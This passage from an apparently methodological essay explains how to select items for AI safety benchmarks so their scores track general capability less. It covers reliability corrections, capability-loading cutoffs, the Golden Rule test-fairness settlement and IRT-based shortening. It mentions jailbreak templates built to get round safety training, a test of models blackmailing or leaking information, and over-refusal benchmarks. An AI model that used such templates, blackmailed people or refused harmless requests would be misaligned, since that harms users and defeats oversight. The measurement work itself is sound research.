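The adjustment is easy to forget. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, stress that a correction must use the reliability of the same amount of data as the score it corrects. The audit of agent benchmarks by Wang and colleagues provides an example. Their test of whether models blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios has two halves that correlate at 0.54, which makes its reliability 0.70. The score correlates with capability at −0.44. Dividing by √0.70 gives −0.53, whereas using the unadjusted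 0.54 would give −0.60. (These are Spearman correlations, for which the correction is only approximate.)

The most common estimate, coefficient alpha, needs no splitting. For k items it is

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total).

For the 80-item version of the pool, this gives 0.815, close to the true value of 0.819. Alpha assumes that all items reflect one common factor equally well. If they don't, it tends to come out low, which makes the correction too large. Widaman, Little and colleagues analyzed six questions about self-esteem, two of them worded negatively, in *On Creating and Using Short Forms of Scales in Secondary Research*. Alpha was just under 0.84. Coefficient omega, which uses factor analysis to estimate each item's loadings, was 0.88 once they gave the negatively worded questions their own factor.

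Split halves, alpha and omega all count anything that the items share as stable, including capability and shared errors, so a high reliability does not show whether the score measures safety. Estimates from a single run also miss anything that shifts a model's whole score on a given day, such as a provider changing the model behind an interface without announcing it. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and acknowledge that their estimates omit such shifts.

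A reliability estimate can show whether a low correlation is mostly noise. The R-Judge score based on harmless records has a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU, and Wang and colleagues report split-half reliabilities of 0.99 for this score and 0.96 for MMLU. Correcting for both reliabilities leaves the correlation at 0.16, so noise from the choice of items doesn't explain the low value.

### Scores at the ceiling

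A benchmark can also lose information because it is too easy or too hard, and reliability estimates may not reveal this loss. If a model refuses every request on every run, repeated runs agree perfectly. But the score can't distinguish between two models at the maximum, even if one is safer.

Wang and colleagues had this problem with their jailbreak test, which wraps forbidden requests in a template designed to get around a model's safety training. With a single role-play template, 11 of the 22 models refused every request and tied for first place. When they averaged the scores over three published templates, no model had the maximum score. They then compared the jailbreak scores with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The correlation between the two, adjusted for capability, was 0.50 with one template and 0.72 with three.

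The ceiling may largely explain why the correlation was below 0.72 with only one template. But the two extra templates also tripled the number of responses, which reduces ordinary noise, and they changed what the test measures. Resisting three different attacks is a broader property than resisting one well-known role-play prompt, and AgentHarm may be closer to that broader property. The estimate of 0.72 is also imprecise, since there are only 19 models and the interval from resampling their developers runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

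Li and Ni's rule is to average over such variations when the reported result doesn't name the variation and any version could stand in for another, because differences between versions are then noise. If the result does name the variation, each version measures something different and needs its own score. When in doubt, they keep the versions separate, because averaging can hide a reversal. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, one model led another by 3.8 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 with two. For jailbreaks, averaging suits a claim about resistance to jailbreaks in general, provided that the builder chooses the templates before seeing which ones produce the preferred correlation.

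One can check for a ceiling or floor by counting how many models have the maximum or minimum total score, and how many items nearly all models pass or fail. Correcting for attenuation doesn't fix either problem, because the formula assumes random error around a stable score. The remedy is to use harder items if there is a ceiling, or easier items if there is a floor.

### Limits of the correction

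Dividing by √reliability is safe when reliability is high and well estimated. When reliability is low, a small error in its estimate changes the corrected correlation a lot, and the result can even exceed 1. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives an example from a study of 488 schoolchildren in which two self-image questionnaires correlated at 0.57. Their reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation was 1.03. Moss's 95% interval starts at 0.84, so the questionnaires may not measure the same thing.

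Li and Ni found more extreme cases when they correlated two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn. They did this separately for 100 classes of about 500 images each, averaging both measures over two training runs. The textbook correction gave values beyond 1 or −1 in 70 of the classes. In their alternative, they first test whether each reliability is distinguishable from zero. If either is not, they report the correlation uncorrected and label it that way. If both are, they divide by the upper confidence limits of the reliabilities, which keeps the correction small.

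They also simulated how much a correction helps. With 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, their rule made no correction 87% of the time and was about as accurate as never correcting. With 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. For a benchmark, the units would be models, and even Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192. But a reliability of 0.2 would be very poor for a benchmark. At 0.8 with 50 units, the textbook formula did as well as versions with safeguards against extreme values.

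Even a well-behaved correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few models. One of Moss's examples has a sample of 100, a measured correlation of 0.20, and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The corrected value is 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to almost 1. His method is deliberately cautious, but in his simulations the usual interval, which treats the reliabilities as known, is far too narrow for samples below 200. A builder should therefore report the measured correlation, the reliabilities and the number of models next to any corrected value, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does.

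The formula also assumes that errors in the two scores are independent. If a faulty setup cuts a model's responses short in both the safety and the capability tests, the shared error can raise the measured correlation, and dividing by √reliability raises it further. Running the two sets of tests separately, with different graders where possible, makes shared errors less likely.

### Noise first, then capability

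Items whose scores are mostly noise have capability loadings near zero, so a rule that drops the items with the highest loadings will keep nearly all of them. As the rule drops other items, the noisy ones make up a larger share of the benchmark, which lowers the measured correlation further. A builder should therefore deal with noise before looking at loadings.

The builder first checks for ceilings and floors and sets aside items that don't separate models. Next, the builder runs every model several times, regrades a sample of the responses, and averages the runs. Items whose item-rest correlation is still near zero are candidates for removal, but someone should read each one first and repair it if the prompt or grading is flawed. An item that gives consistent results and covers a topic of its own can stay or move to a separate score. The builder then re-estimates the reliability and the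 noise-corrected correlation for the remaining items before judging them by their capability loadings.

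## Setting a cutoff on each item's capability loading

An item cutoff is the simplest way to make a safety benchmark track general capability less. The builder estimates each item's capability loading, picks a cutoff, such as 0.20, and drops every item whose loading exceeds it. The capability score used to estimate the loadings has to come from benchmarks that share no items with the safety benchmark.

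Under this rule, each item passes or fails on its own, because a capability loading, unlike an item-total correlation, doesn't depend on the other items in the benchmark. A builder can add items without re-examining the old ones, and can explain why any given item was dropped.

A specific cutoff value is hard to justify. The 40% convention of Ren and colleagues applies to whole benchmarks and would be far too lenient for single items. If 100 items each load 0.39 on capability and 0.25 on the safety component, all pass a cutoff of 0.40, but their total score correlates with capability at 0.83.

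In the invented pool of 100 items, a cutoff of 0.20 removes only the 20 capability-heavy items. A cutoff of 0.10 also removes the 50 mixed items, which all load 0.15. The last column of the table shows the results when the builder removes the noise-dominated items first and then applies the lower cutoff.

| | Cutoff 0.20 | Cutoff 0.10 | Cutoff 0.10, noise items removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items kept | 80 | 30 | 10 |
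| Capability correlation | 0.395 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Noise-corrected correlation | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with the safety component | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Reliability | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The lower cutoff nearly eliminates the capability correlation, but two thirds of the 30 items it keeps are noise, and their total is a much worse measure of the safety component. Removing the noise items before applying the cutoff leaves only ten items, which track the safety component as well as the 80 items do. Their measured capability correlation is slightly higher than that of the 30 items, but the two correlations are the same after correcting for noise.

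The number of items kept drops from 80 to 30 as the cutoff passes 0.15, because half the pool has exactly that loading. Real loadings are more spread out, but many may still cluster around one value, and a small change to a cutoff near it can then remove a large part of the benchmark.

### Variants of the cutoff

A one-sided cutoff drops only items with high positive loadings, while an absolute cutoff also drops items with strongly negative ones. Suppose a benchmark has 20 items that load 0.30 on capability and 20 that load −0.30, all with a safety loading of 0.25. The capability loadings cancel, so the total score is uncorrelated with capability. An absolute cutoff of 0.20 removes all 40 items. A one-sided cutoff of 0.20 removes only the first 20 and leaves a total that correlates with capability at −0.68.

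A benchmark that combines harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful could have items whose capability loadings differ in sign. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' estimated abilities on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with their ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. A model that refuses a lot does well on the first two and badly on the third. If more capable models in a pool also refuse more, the harmful requests will tend to have positive loadings and the harmless ones negative loadings.

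Another variant drops an item only if its loading is significantly greater than zero. This can be more lenient than a fixed cutoff because it keeps items when there is too little data to show that they track capability. With 30 models, a loading must exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. In the invented pool, this rule would keep about 77 items on average, including four of the capability-heavy ones, and the total score would correlate with capability at about 0.45. The threshold falls to 0.14 with 192 models and 0.06 with 1,000, so a builder could keep more items by testing fewer models.

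Benchmark designers can reverse the burden of proof and keep an item only if the data show that its loading is below 0.20. The estimated loading would then have to be below about 0.08 with 192 models and below −0.14 with 26 models. Most items with no relation to capability would fail the test with 26 models.

All these variants ignore how much the item says about the safety component. Psychologists who write personality questionnaires have long faced a similar problem, because people tend to agree with statements that make them look good. Jackson and Messick (1960), in *Desirability Scale Values and Dispersions for MMPI Items*, asked 171 college students to rate how desirable a characteristic each of 566 statements described. The statements came from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. Jackson later selected items for his own personality scales with an index that compares an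 item's relation to its scale with its relation to desirability:

differential reliability index = √(r<sub>scale</sub>² − r<sub>desirability</sub>²).

Here r<sub>scale</sub> is the item's correlation with the total of its own scale, and r<sub>desirability</sub> is its correlation with a separate scale of socially desirable responding. An item that correlates more strongly with desirability than with its own scale has no real-valued index and fails. For other items, a higher index is better.

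For a safety benchmark, the capability loading replaces r<sub>desirability</sub>. If the builder knew the safety loadings and used them for r<sub>scale</sub>, the safety-heavy items in the invented pool would have an index of 0.40, the mixed items 0.20 and the noise-dominated items 0, while the capability-heavy items would fail. Ranking items this way is better than ranking them by capability loading alone, which puts the noise-dominated items first.

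In practice the builder has only the benchmark's own total, which in the full pool correlates with capability at 0.62. An item with a capability loading of 0.30 and a safety loading of 0.17 would correlate with that total at about 0.31 and narrowly pass, even though capability accounts for three times as much of the item's variance as the safety component. The builder can reduce this problem by subtracting from each model's total the part that its capability score predicts, then correlating the item with the remainder.

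Unlike the other variants, a cutoff on the ratio of the two loadings limits the total score's correlation with capability. If every kept item's capability loading is at most 0.44 times its safety loading, then under the two-component model that correlation can't exceed 0.40, however many items there are. But the rule is stricter than it needs to be. It would drop all the mixed items, which have a ratio of 0.60, although some of them could stay if the safety-heavy items balanced them. The ratio is also hard to estimate, since it combines the errors of two loadings and becomes very unstable when the safety loading is small.

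### How uncertain the loadings are

Every cutoff depends on loadings estimated from a small pool of models. When an item's true loading is zero, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models.

| Models | Standard error of a zero loading | Loading needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 26 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 77 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
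| 192 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Ren and colleagues had 26 models in their main pool, and Wang and colleagues had 18 that completed all three of their broad agent benchmarks. With 26 models, an item with an estimated loading of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.55. A one-sided cutoff of 0.20 would drop about one in six of the items that have no relation to capability, and a cutoff on the absolute value would drop one in three. Distinguishing a loading of 0.15 from one of 0.20 with any confidence would take about 1,600 models.

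The next table shows the effect of applying a one-sided cutoff to estimated loadings in the invented pool of items. The figures are averages over many possible pools of models. The capability correlation and the reliability are the true values for the items kept, which a builder could learn only by testing an unlimited number of new models.

| Cutoff | Loadings estimated from | Items kept | Capability correlation | Reliability |
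|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Unlimited models | 80 | 0.395 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 192 models | 68 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 26 models | 55 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | Unlimited models | 30 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 192 models | 38 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 26 models | 40 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

At a cutoff of 0.20, sampling error mainly causes the rule to drop items unnecessarily. With 26 models, the rule removes nearly all the capability-heavy items but also about 20 of the 50 mixed ones, more or less at random. Losing those mixed items hardly changes the capability correlation, so the benchmark becomes shorter and less reliable for no benefit.

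With a cutoff of 0.10 and 26 models, the rule mistakenly keeps about 20 mixed items and drops about four of the ten safety-heavy items. The total score's true correlation with capability is then 0.34 instead of 0.07, hardly better than at the higher cutoff. The builder may not notice, because the rule favors items whose loadings came out low by chance, which makes the correlation measured in the same 26 models lower than 0.34.

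These standard errors assume that the models are unrelated. Real pools contain families of models that share training data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen line. Wang and colleagues recalculated their correlations nine times, leaving out a different developer's models each time. The correlation between MMLU and the R-Judge score based on harmless records ranged from 0.04 to 0.32. With GPQA as the capability measure, it ranged from −0.24 to 0.21. If this score were a single item and the cutoff were 0.20, whether it was kept would depend on which developer was left out, and scores on a real single item are even noisier.

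Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested directly how well another item statistic holds up when the models change. The statistic is discrimination, which comes from item response theory, a family of models for the probability that a given test-taker passes a given item. In the version they used, the probability that a model gives the safe response is

σ(a × (ability − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. A high discrimination means that the probability rises steeply as ability passes the item's difficulty. The researchers divided the models at random into two halves and estimated the discriminations in each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and looked up the same items in the second.

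On average over ten random splits, the top 25 items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Regularization, which adds prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

Discrimination differs from capability loading because the "ability" in its formula is whatever the benchmark's own items have in common, estimated from those items and not from an outside capability score. An item can therefore have high discrimination without any relation to capability, or because the whole benchmark follows capability. The percentages may not carry over to loadings either. An unregularized discrimination estimate grows without limit when an item happens to divide the models perfectly, whereas a correlation can never exceed 1, so loadings should shrink less than the 28% figure suggests.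 They should still shrink, because the most extreme estimates in a small pool are partly luck.

A builder can also regularize loadings by pulling each one towards the average. In the invented pool, where the average is 0.18, an estimate of 0.40 from 26 models would shrink to about 0.28. This makes the individual values more realistic, but it doesn't change the order of the items if the same models answered all of them, so it can't show which of two items has the higher true loading.

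### The Golden Rule settlement

Test developers have used a cutoff of this kind on tests for people, in a case that psychologists and lawyers argued over for years. In October 1975, Illinois introduced a new licensing examination for insurance agents, written by Educational Testing Service (ETS). In 1976, the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the examination sued ETS and the state's insurance department. They claimed that the examination discriminated against Black candidates and tested things that an insurance agent doesn't need to know. According to *Conceptualizations of Test Bias and Adverse Impact*, a dissertation on the case (Tesh, 1990), courts dismissed the suit twice before an appeals court revived it in 1980. The parties settled in November 1984, and ETS admitted no wrongdoing.

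The settlement's main provision was a rule for choosing questions. The fullest account is by Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, who were not neutral, as Shapiro had advised the insurer and the other two were partners in its law firm. Within each content area of the examination, ETS had to sort the questions into two types. A question was Type I if it met both of these conditions:

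- The share of correct answers was at least 40% among Black examinees, among White examinees and among all examinees.
- The shares for Black and White examinees differed by no more than 15 percentage points.

All other questions were Type II. The settlement combined this cutoff with a ranking: ETS had to use Type I questions first, starting with the smallest difference between the groups, and could use Type II questions only when an area had no Type I questions left. The ranking used the absolute difference, so a question that favored White examinees by 5 points came before one that favored Black examinees by 10.

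A question failed either condition only if it missed the limit by a statistically significant margin, which allowed for sampling error. For a question that 1,000 people had answered, 100 of them Black, Shapiro and colleagues put the effective limit on the difference at about 20 points instead of 15, though the usual formula gives a figure closer to 24. Smaller samples made the limit looser, as they do with a significance test on capability loadings.

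Nobody seems to have derived the 15-point cutoff from anything. Shapiro and colleagues call it a practical benchmark for spotting relatively large differences. Tesh describes a later settlement in Alabama that gave preference to questions with a difference of at most 5 points. Tesh also describes Texas bills that would have banned questions with differences above 10 or 15 points.

The published results show how modest differences on single questions add up. Shapiro and colleagues report that on six older forms of the general part of the life insurance examination, still in use in 1986, White examinees averaged about 11 percentage points higher per question than Black examinees, which is within the 15-point limit. Yet in 1985, 83% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance examination, a difference of 24 points. That difference also depends on the pass mark,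 not only on how differences between questions add up. But candidates pass or fail on their total score, and a limit on each question still allowed a large difference in the total.

The average difference per question was about 9 points on three forms assembled under the settlement, compared with 11 on the older forms. Shapiro and colleagues also compared passing rates in 1985 and 1987, allowing for education. The Black passing rate rose by 4.5 standard errors, while the White rate showed no significant change. They compared different candidates in different years and had no control state outside the settlement, so other changes could have contributed. Gregory Anrig, the president of ETS, had written in 1987 that the results so far gave no sign of a higher Black passing rate.

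Shapiro and colleagues also argue that the rule did not harm the examination's quality. The average correlation between a question and the total score was 0.46 on the older general forms and 0.45 on the new ones. But they complain that ETS gave the rule lower priority than its usual requirements, which included minimum correlations with the total. That would explain both why the quality held up and why the group differences shrank so little. The Illinois settlement was therefore a fairly weak test of what happens when small group differences take priority in choosing questions.

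### What stricter tests of the rule found

The rule had more effect when Linn and Drasgow (1987) applied it to SAT questions in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*. According to Tesh, only 25 of 85 verbal questions qualified as Type I. The rule rejected many hard questions on which Black and White examinees did about equally well, because too few people in either group answered them correctly. Linn and Drasgow concluded that the rule was ineffective at detecting biased questions and might undermine reliability and validity. They also thought it could increase the average difference between the groups.

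Marco (1988), in *Does the Use of Test Assembly Procedures Proposed in Legislation Make Any Difference …?*, assembled simulated SAT forms under four versions of the rule. Tesh reports that fewer than 17% of the questions met both conditions. On the verbal form closest to the settlement, reliability fell from 0.89 to 0.82 for Black examinees and from 0.90 to 0.85 for White examinees. Reliability barely changed on the mathematics form. Some versions of the rule increased the difference in average scores.

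Marco, like Linn and Drasgow, found that questions of middling difficulty had the largest group differences. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose two groups differ by half a standard deviation in whatever determines their answers to a question. On a question of middling difficulty, about 60% of one group and 40% of the other answer correctly, a difference of 20 points. On a very hard question, about 11% and 4% do, a difference of 7 points. The difference shrinks in the same way on very easy questions. Choosing questions with small differences therefore favors those that nearly everyone gets right or wrong, which do little to distinguish one person from another.

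The same compression affects capability loadings. If a continuous tendency underlies each pass or fail and correlates with capability at 0.40, an item's loading will be about 0.32 when half the models pass but only 0.19 when 95% pass. A cutoff of 0.20 drops the first item and keeps the second, although capability influences both equally. An item that nearly all models pass has little weight in the total score, so keeping it adds little to the total's correlation with capability. But the cutoff removes items that separate the models. A builder can avoid this uneven treatment by using the biserial correlation, which estimates capability's correlation with the underlying tendency and which ETS reported for its own questions.

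The best evidence comes from examinations that people actually took. In *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*, Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987) used two types of question from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. For each type, they built forms that maximized the score difference between Black and White examinees and forms that minimized it, keeping content and average difficulty the same. They gave these forms and ordinary control forms to random samples of examinees. Random assignment rules out the explanation that different kinds of people took different forms.

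The manipulation changed the group difference as intended. Tesh gives the other results for the minimized forms.

| | First question type: control | First question type: minimized | Second question type: control | Second question type: minimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (alpha), all examinees | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Reliability, White examinees only | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
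| Average correlation of a question with the total | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Removing a stable difference between people from a test inevitably lowers its reliability somewhat, because that difference counts towards the reliable variance. This can't explain the loss in the second row, where everyone belongs to the same group. The questions with small group differences were also worse at distinguishing White examinees from one another. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the minimized forms would need roughly 40% and 60% more questions to be as reliable as the controls.

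The forms also correlated slightly less with other sections of the test. They correlated slightly more with undergraduate grades, but the grades were self-reported and many examinees gave none. Only 64 Black examinees took the minimized forms, so the estimate of how much the group difference shrank is imprecise. The loss of reliability is better supported, because more than a thousand White examinees took each form.

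Tesh ran her own analysis of 1,807 Georgia students' answers to four school tests in reading and mathematics, keeping only the Type I questions. The average scores of Black and White students moved closer together, but the tests became less reliable and predicted later scores less accurately. She found no consistent reduction in bias. Part of the loss in reliability and accuracy presumably came from shortening the tests, which any rule that removes questions would do.

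### The case for the settlement

Shapiro and colleagues argue that if two questions cover the same material equally well, fairness requires using the one with the smaller difference between groups, whatever causes the difference. They reject the premise that the rule was a way of finding biased questions, so to them it doesn't matter that the rule can't separate bias from a real difference in knowledge.

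Their criticism of the usual alternatives is stronger than this argument from fairness, and it applies directly to safety benchmarks. Suppose a test has 80 fair questions and 20 that also favor one group. The unfair questions share an extra source of variation, so they will tend to correlate most strongly with the total. A developer who prefers high item-total correlations will keep them, and each new version of the test will be more biased than the last. The invented pool has the same problem, since its capability-heavy items have the highest item-rest correlations.

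ETS preferred to compare people from different groups who had the same total score and look for questions on which they still differed. Shapiro and colleagues object that this method assumes the total score is fair. If every question disadvantaged one group by the same amount, the total scores would include that disadvantage and no question would stand out. A capability loading avoids this problem because the capability score comes from outside the benchmark.

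They reply to Linn and Drasgow that the criticism assumes the groups differ in underlying ability, which nobody can demonstrate. This is a fair point about bias, because evidence from the test alone can't show that the whole test is fair. But the reply doesn't apply to Hackett and colleagues' finding that minimized forms were less reliable even within one group, because that finding doesn't depend on any assumption about how the groups compare.

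Tesh also describes a middle position from the psychologist Lloyd Bond, who thought it reasonable to consider group differences when choosing between questions and objected only to fixed and arbitrary limits. If two questions correlate about equally with the total or with an outside criterion, the developer could pick the one with the smaller group difference. A benchmark builder could similarly use capability loadings to choose between items with similar safety loadings. The builder would need more items than the benchmark requires and a way to estimate their safety loadings.

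### Why a group difference is not a capability loading

The precedent supports some conclusions about safety benchmarks better than others, because a difference between groups of people differs in kind from a difference in capability. A licensing examination is meant to measure knowledge of insurance. Groups may really differ in that knowledge, for instance because of schooling or preparation, and the questions that measure it best will then show the largest differences between groups. Critics of the settlement feared that the rule would discard exactly these questions. A safety benchmark is not meant to measure capability, so an item that closely tracks capability is usually a poor one.

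The critics' objection still applies wherever safe behavior requires ability. A model can't warn a user about a drug combination that it doesn't know is dangerous. An item that tests for this warning will have a high capability loading, and dropping it removes something the benchmark ought to cover. The settlement reduced a similar risk by applying its rule separately within each content area. A benchmark builder can do the same, so that a cutoff doesn't eliminate a whole topic.

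Failing the insurance examination kept people out of a job, so it can be reasonable to accept a somewhat less accurate test to avoid excluding qualified candidates. This fairness argument does not apply to models, which have no comparable claim to equal scores. A benchmark's capability correlation is lowered to measure safety better, so a cutoff that makes the total a worse measure of the safety component has no offsetting benefit.

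ETS could also estimate the difference on a question far more precisely than a benchmark builder can estimate a loading from 26 models, or even from 192. Individual forms of the Illinois examination had between about 900 and 3,900 examinees, though sometimes only about 100 of them were Black. ETS identified each examinee's group from a single question about race, whereas a capability score depends on which benchmarks the builder includes. An item that passes the cutoff with one set of benchmarks may fail with another.

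## Keeping a fixed fraction of the items

An item cutoff limits how closely each kept item can track capability, but the number of items kept varies by benchmark. A builder who needs a benchmark of a certain length can instead estimate every item's capability loading and keep a fixed fraction of the items with the lowest loadings, such as the lowest half.

For the total score to be unrelated to capability, the "lowest" correlation has to mean the one closest to zero. A ranking that puts −0.40 below 0 would first keep the items on which weaker models do best. This would be a serious problem for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge that counts wrong answers as safe. In *BenchMIRT* (2026), an item-by-item analysis of 16 benchmarks by the nonprofit AI institute Ai2, WMDP scores correlate at −0.89 with estimated reasoning ability across 100 open models.

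### What the fraction settles

Keeping a fixed fraction of the items determines the benchmark's length, and therefore the cost of running it. For example, keeping half of HarmBench always leaves 200 items, regardless of the items' loadings or how accurately the builder estimated them.

Cost alone is a weak reason to shorten some benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to collect roughly 370,000 responses from 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Benchmarks that use agent tasks or human graders cost far more per response, so shortening them saves more.

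A builder can also protect coverage by ranking items within each content category and keeping the same share of each. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Keeping half of each category would leave about 100, 50 and 50 items. If the items are grouped by topic instead, the smallest group has 22, so keeping a tenth of it would leave two.

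This protection can leave the total more correlated with capability. Suppose the 20 capability-heavy items in the invented pool are the only ones about drug interactions. Keeping the lowest half of the whole pool drops the topic entirely, and the total correlates with capability at 0.30. Keeping half of the drug items and half of the others leaves ten capability-heavy items, and the correlation is 0.54.

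Neither version of the rule sets the capability correlation or the reliability. Both still depend on the loadings of the remaining items.

### The same fraction on two benchmarks

The effect of keeping half the items depends on how the loadings are distributed. Two invented benchmarks each have 100 items. Every item has a safety loading of 0.30, and the average capability loading is 0.25 in both benchmarks.

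| | Uneven benchmark | Even benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Capability loadings | 50 items at 0.05, 50 at 0.45 | 50 items at 0.20, 50 at 0.30 |
| Capability correlation, all items | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Capability correlation, lowest half | 0.15 | 0.52 |

In the uneven benchmark, half of the items cause nearly all of the total score's correlation with capability, and the rule removes them. The items it keeps in the even benchmark are almost as closely related to capability as the ones it drops. Keeping a smaller share would bring the even benchmark's correlation below 0.40 only if seven or fewer items remained, and only because a test that short is noisy. The correlation corrected for noise would still be 0.55.

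A cutoff of 0.10 would keep 50 items in the uneven benchmark and none in the even one. An empty result is useless as a benchmark, but it helps diagnose the problem. The fraction rule doesn't provide this information because it always returns a benchmark of the requested length, even if no selection of items would solve the problem.

Real safety benchmarks differ a lot in how strongly they correlate with general reasoning. In Ai2's analysis, the correlation is −0.16 for StrongReject, a jailbreak test, 0.32 for HarmBench and 0.85 for BBQ. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) also found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks 53 models more similarly to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Dropping half of StrongReject's items would mostly make its score less reliable. BBQ could benefit more, and it may resemble the uneven benchmark because its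 ambiguous and disambiguated questions correlate very differently with capability.

Keeping a round fraction of the items can drop more of them than necessary. WildJailbreak has 2,250 items, of which 250 are harmless prompts. Ai2 found that the harmless prompts lean towards general reasoning, while the harmful ones lean towards safety. If the high loadings are all among those 250, dropping a ninth of the benchmark is enough. A rule that keeps half would drop another 875 items for little benefit.

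### The lowest half of the invented pool

The half of the invented pool with the lowest capability loadings contains the 20 noise-dominated items (loading 0), the ten safety-heavy items (loading 0.05), and 20 of the 50 mixed items. The mixed items all have the same loading, so the choice among them is arbitrary. The table compares this half with a random half and with the 50 lowest-loading items left after the builder removes the noise items.

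| | Full pool | Random half | Lowest half | Noise removed, then lowest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability correlation | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Noise-corrected correlation | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with the safety component | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Reliability | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Keeping the half of the items that correlate least with capability improves on the full pool, lowering the total score's noise-corrected correlation with capability from 0.66 to 0.36. But this half has a reliability of 0.67, compared with 0.81 for a random half, so the shorter length explains only part of the loss in reliability. Reliability also falls because two fifths of the kept items measure nothing.

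Removing the noise items first gives a much better measure of the safety component at the same length. The correlation with capability is higher, partly because there is less noise to weaken it and partly because 20 more mixed items replace the noise items. A builder who wants the noise-corrected correlation below 0.40 could keep 40 items instead of 50, which brings it just under that value and leaves a reliability of 0.81.

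Keeping a smaller fraction makes the preference for noise worse. A cutoff of 0.10 would keep the lowest 30 items, and two thirds of those are noise. The lowest 20 are all noise, and they would rank as the best benchmark by capability correlation alone, because theirs is zero, even though their reliability is also zero.

These figures assume that the builder knows the true loadings. With loadings estimated from 26 unrelated models, the kept half would contain on average about 27 mixed items, 16 noise items and seven safety-heavy ones. Its true correlation with capability would be roughly 0.36 instead of 0.30. The finished benchmark would still have exactly 50 items, so the builder would see no sign of the mistakes in it.

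### Selecting items for information

Most research on shortening benchmarks ranks items in nearly the opposite way, by how much they reveal about differences between models. The usual measure is Fisher information, which comes from item response theory. It expresses how much one response narrows down the estimate of a model's ability. In the two-parameter logistic model, where an item has a difficulty and a discrimination, it is

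information = a² × P × (1 − P),

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that the model gives the safe response. An item with a discrimination of 1 and an even chance of a safe response has an information of 0.25. Doubling the discrimination raises this to 1. If the model is 95% certain to respond safely, however, the second item's information is only 0.19, because its answer is nearly a foregone conclusion.

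The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information. Four items with an information of 1 each give a standard error of 0.5, the same as sixteen items with an information of 0.25 each. A short test of well-chosen items can therefore be as precise as a much longer one.

The most informative items for one model may be uninformative about another, because P differs between models. An adaptive test therefore chooses each new item based on the model's answers so far, while a static test gives every model the same items, chosen to be informative across the whole pool. A builder can add up the loadings of a static test's items. An adaptive test has no fixed set of loadings, so the builder has to correlate the final ability estimates with capability directly.

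The formula assumes that one ability explains all the responses. Stewart and colleagues tested this on HarmBench with 81 models. Fitting separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests predicted held-out responses better than any single-ability version (a log-loss of 0.258, against 0.322 for the best single-ability version, where lower is better). A single-ability fit to HarmBench therefore blends several abilities.

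### How far safety benchmarks can be shortened

Spagliardi and colleagues applied an adaptive method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models, fitted the items on the rest, and checked how closely a shortened test's ranking of the ten matched the full benchmark's. They aimed for a Spearman correlation of 0.90. With ten models, a typical model is then about one place away from its position in the full ranking.

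They also computed the coefficient of variation of the discriminations (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A high value means that a few items account for most of the separation between models. The last column of the table gives the rank agreement for the same number of items picked at random.

| Benchmark | Items | Coefficient of variation | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Agreement with random items |
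|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.78 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.73 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 0.93 | not reached at 3,000 | 0.97 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 |

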